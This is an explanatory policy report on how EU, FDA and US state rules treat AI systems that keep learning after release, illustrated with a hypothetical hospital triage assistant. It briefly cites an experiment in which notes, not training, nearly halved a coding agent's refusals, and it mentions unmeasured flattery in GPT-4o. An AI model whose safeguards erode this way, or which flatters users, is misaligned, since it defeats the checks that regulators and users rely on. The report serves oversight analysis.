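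OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared standards under which every company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross set levels of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek, explains that they would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also be a poor way to decide when to review a model that keeps learning, because the model could stop refusing most of the requests it used to refuse while predicting ordinary text as well as before.

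## Do existing rules cover AI systems that change after release?

Safety regulators have traditionally approved a product once and expected it to stay largely unchanged. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, and its maker generally has to apply again to change it. A device that learned every night could need hundreds of applications a year. European and American rules on medical AI therefore let makers clear planned changes in advance. Laws on the most powerful general-purpose models depend more on computing power and new releases, so they can fail to cover what a model learns from its users.

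We can compare the rules using a hypothetical hospital AI assistant that reads patients' records and vital signs and ranks patients by how soon they need a doctor. Nurses move a patient up or down the list when they disagree with the ranking. Every night, the company that makes the assistant trains it on that day's corrections.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants and AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Before release, the provider, usually the company that sells the system, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The hospital assistant would almost certainly need this assessment.

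Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the modified system needs a new assessment even if the same hospital goes on using it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that under general EU product guidance, makers need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

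Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance. The hospital assistant's maker could therefore have its nightly training assessed once, along with limits on how far the assistant's accuracy may change. An update that exceeded those limits could require a new assessment.

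Two other provisions apply even when every update stays within the limits. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into a system's later inputs. Suppose the assistant ranks patients with unusual symptoms too low. Nurses check those patients less often, so they make fewer corrections, and the low rankings are used as correct examples in the next night's training. The company might prevent this by having nurses check a random sample of low-ranked patients. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system is in use.

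*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe future changes. CERRE gives the example of a recruitment system that a company retrains on the past year's applications. The data is the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether the retrained system needs a new assessment may depend on how broadly the provider wrote the original one, which gives providers a reason to write it broadly. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines.

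An update can also harm a system that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, one program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another company's program uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm after surgery. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm program may perform worse. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, although the risk to patients has changed.

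These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that technical standards and the national bodies needed for assessments had fallen behind schedule. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

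### General-purpose models and the one-third test

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties under the Act, which began to apply in August 2025. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further still counts as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. The guidelines also say that another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and that those duties cover only the modification.

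Small updates will hardly ever reach that threshold. Suppose the hospital assistant's maker starts with somebody else's model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on a million tokens of corrections a night. If each token takes the same computing power, a third of the original training is 5 trillion tokens. Reaching the threshold would take five million nights, or nearly 14,000 years, even if regulators added all the updates together. Reinforcement learning needs more computing power per token because the model also has to generate answers, but even if it needed a thousand times more, the company would stay below the threshold for more than 13 years.

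The company would still have to follow the high-risk rules, because those depend on what the assistant is for. CERRE sees a gap where an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody set it up to do, such as comparing job applicants. The Act makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for the result, but here no person or company has deliberately changed it.

The Act is also unclear about A/B tests on live users, such as those that Cursor and OpenAI run. It exempts research before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated way to run such tests for high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

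### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has a more detailed system. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain, and FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same three parts in its summary of the current version:

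- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It also specifies whether software makes the change automatically, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital's device adapts separately.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
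- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The guidance covers automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but warns that they add complexity and suggests setting boundaries on them. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. The maker should keep its test data away from the people developing the model, and compare each new version with both the original device and the last version. The maker must not install a version that misses a pass mark because of the planned change. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

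One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the original detects 90% and the margin is two points, no later version may fall below 88%, however many updates the maker releases. In one scenario, retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't add this to the device's approved uses without a new application, because the plan included no way of testing it.

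The hospital assistant's maker would find it hard to write a plan for nightly updates. The FDA asks how a maker establishes the correct answer for each case, including how many clinicians judge it and their qualifications. A correction on a busy ward is one nurse's opinion, so the company might need a second clinician to confirm it before training. Testing 365 versions a year on the same patients' records would also gradually reveal their contents, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. Users need to know what has changed, and devices that carry an official identifier need a new one for each version. Monthly updates would make all of this much easier.

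Some hospital software is not subject to most of these requirements. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. An assistant that explained each ranking might qualify for this lighter oversight, but nurses with many patients may not have time to check the explanations.

### How makers use the plans

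*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve under an approved plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker retrained it and tested it on patients whose data was not used in training. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve doesn't learn between updates, so this case shows that the procedure works for occasional retraining but doesn't show whether it would work for continual learning.

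Most makers of AI devices did not use change control plans, according to research covering 2023 to 2025 that RAPS describes in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices. According to RAPS, an FDA official also said at a 2025 conference that companies still propose plans for changes that never needed a new application.

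European makers may soon have the same option under medical-device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that makers often sell devices with frozen models because a new assessment costs so much, and that the reform would introduce change control plans. But a plan can cover only changes the maker foresees when applying, and makers often can't foresee how new kinds of AI will change.

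### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does later. Different events trigger different duties:

| Duty in California | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on the model | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
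| Review the company's safety framework | At least once a year, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months, for the same large developers |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if lives are in danger |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

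California's law doesn't define "substantially modified", which would be a problem if a frontier model were updated as often as Cursor's Composer. If every version counted as substantially modified, the developer would have to produce about five reports a day. If no single version did, the model could change a great deal in a year without a new report, because the yearly review covers the company's framework, not the model.

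The hospital assistant would probably fall outside both laws. If it runs on another company's frontier model, that company must report on the version it releases, but not on what the hospital's copy learns later.

### Does training compute still indicate ability?

Legislators use computing power as a threshold because developers can calculate it before release and it singles out the few companies with the largest models. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning during use makes computing power a less reliable guide, since a model can gain abilities after training ends. If every user's copy changes, there will be at least as many models as users. Some legal scholars would prefer to regulate companies' practices instead of their models. Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to weaken that approach too, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its own work.

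A 2026 column in Mint, by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, goes further and predicts that small models could learn abilities expected only of much larger ones while staying below every regulatory threshold. A law firm's model, for example, might become exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could use. The column's main evidence is SEAL's result on ARC puzzles, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles within the model's reach, so the result doesn't show that a small model can overtake much larger ones.

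There is better evidence that training compute is a poor guide to changes in safety. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the notes that nearly halved a coding agent's refusals required no training compute.

Thresholds for computing power can still identify the developers that need a safety framework, because building a broadly capable model still takes a lot of it. They are much less useful for deciding when to retest a released model. A rule could instead require a new review when a model's behaviour differs from the approved version's by a set amount, but someone would have to keep measuring the difference.

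### Who is liable for what a customer taught the system?

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it. The developer understands the model best but no longer controls what it learns. The software company knows the insurance business and its rules, and chose to offer a model that learns.

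The Mint column proposes dividing responsibility for AI the way it is divided for electricity, where the power company is responsible up to the meter and the household for the wiring and appliances beyond it. AI developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and their liability would then end. Businesses that deploy the model would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken, which would give them a strong reason to be careful about what they teach it.

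The analogy works best when a customer chooses the training data and runs the training itself. It fits the hospital assistant badly because the nurses only correct a list, while the company decides which corrections to use, how to train on them and whether to install the result. Strict liability would make the hospital pay for mistakes in a process it can't inspect. It would also give the company less reason to improve that process, unless a court found the company's safeguards inadequate.

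European law assigns responsibility for changes to an AI system mainly to whoever controls them. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused after the sale by updates it controls. A patient harmed by one of the assistant's nightly updates could therefore seek compensation from the company. If the hospital had retrained the assistant without the company's involvement, the hospital might count as the manufacturer.

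These rules are harder to apply when both sides contribute. If the company's training method exaggerates a bias in the nurses' corrections, a court would have to work out how much each contributed. It could do so only if somebody had kept the corrections and a copy of each version of the system.

### Would fixed limits protect people?

A frozen model also has risks, because patients, treatments and measuring equipment change. Suppose a new infection reaches the hospital, and nurses keep moving patients with its early signs up the list. If the approved plan allows retraining on such corrections, the assistant can learn the pattern within days. But if recognising the infection depends on a new blood test that the plan doesn't mention, the company has to apply again, and the assistant keeps ranking these patients too low in the meantime.

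A company could avoid this by writing a plan broad enough to cover almost anything, but approval of such a plan would mean little. The FDA tries to prevent such broad plans by asking for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A more flexible plan could leave open what the assistant learns but limit the results, such as by requiring that it never miss more emergencies than the original version did. That protects patients only from failures that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not measure flattery.

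Regulators could also monitor each copy while people use it. Wilf-Townsend warns that this could invade users' privacy, since a record of what a personal assistant has learned contains details of its owner's life. Monitoring would be easier to justify in a hospital, which already keeps confidential records and has staff who can investigate errors.

The low use of change control plans doesn't show whether the FDA's limits are too tight, because makers may not need to update their devices often. Researchers could compare the diagnostic errors of devices that update under a plan with those of similar devices that don't update, over several years.
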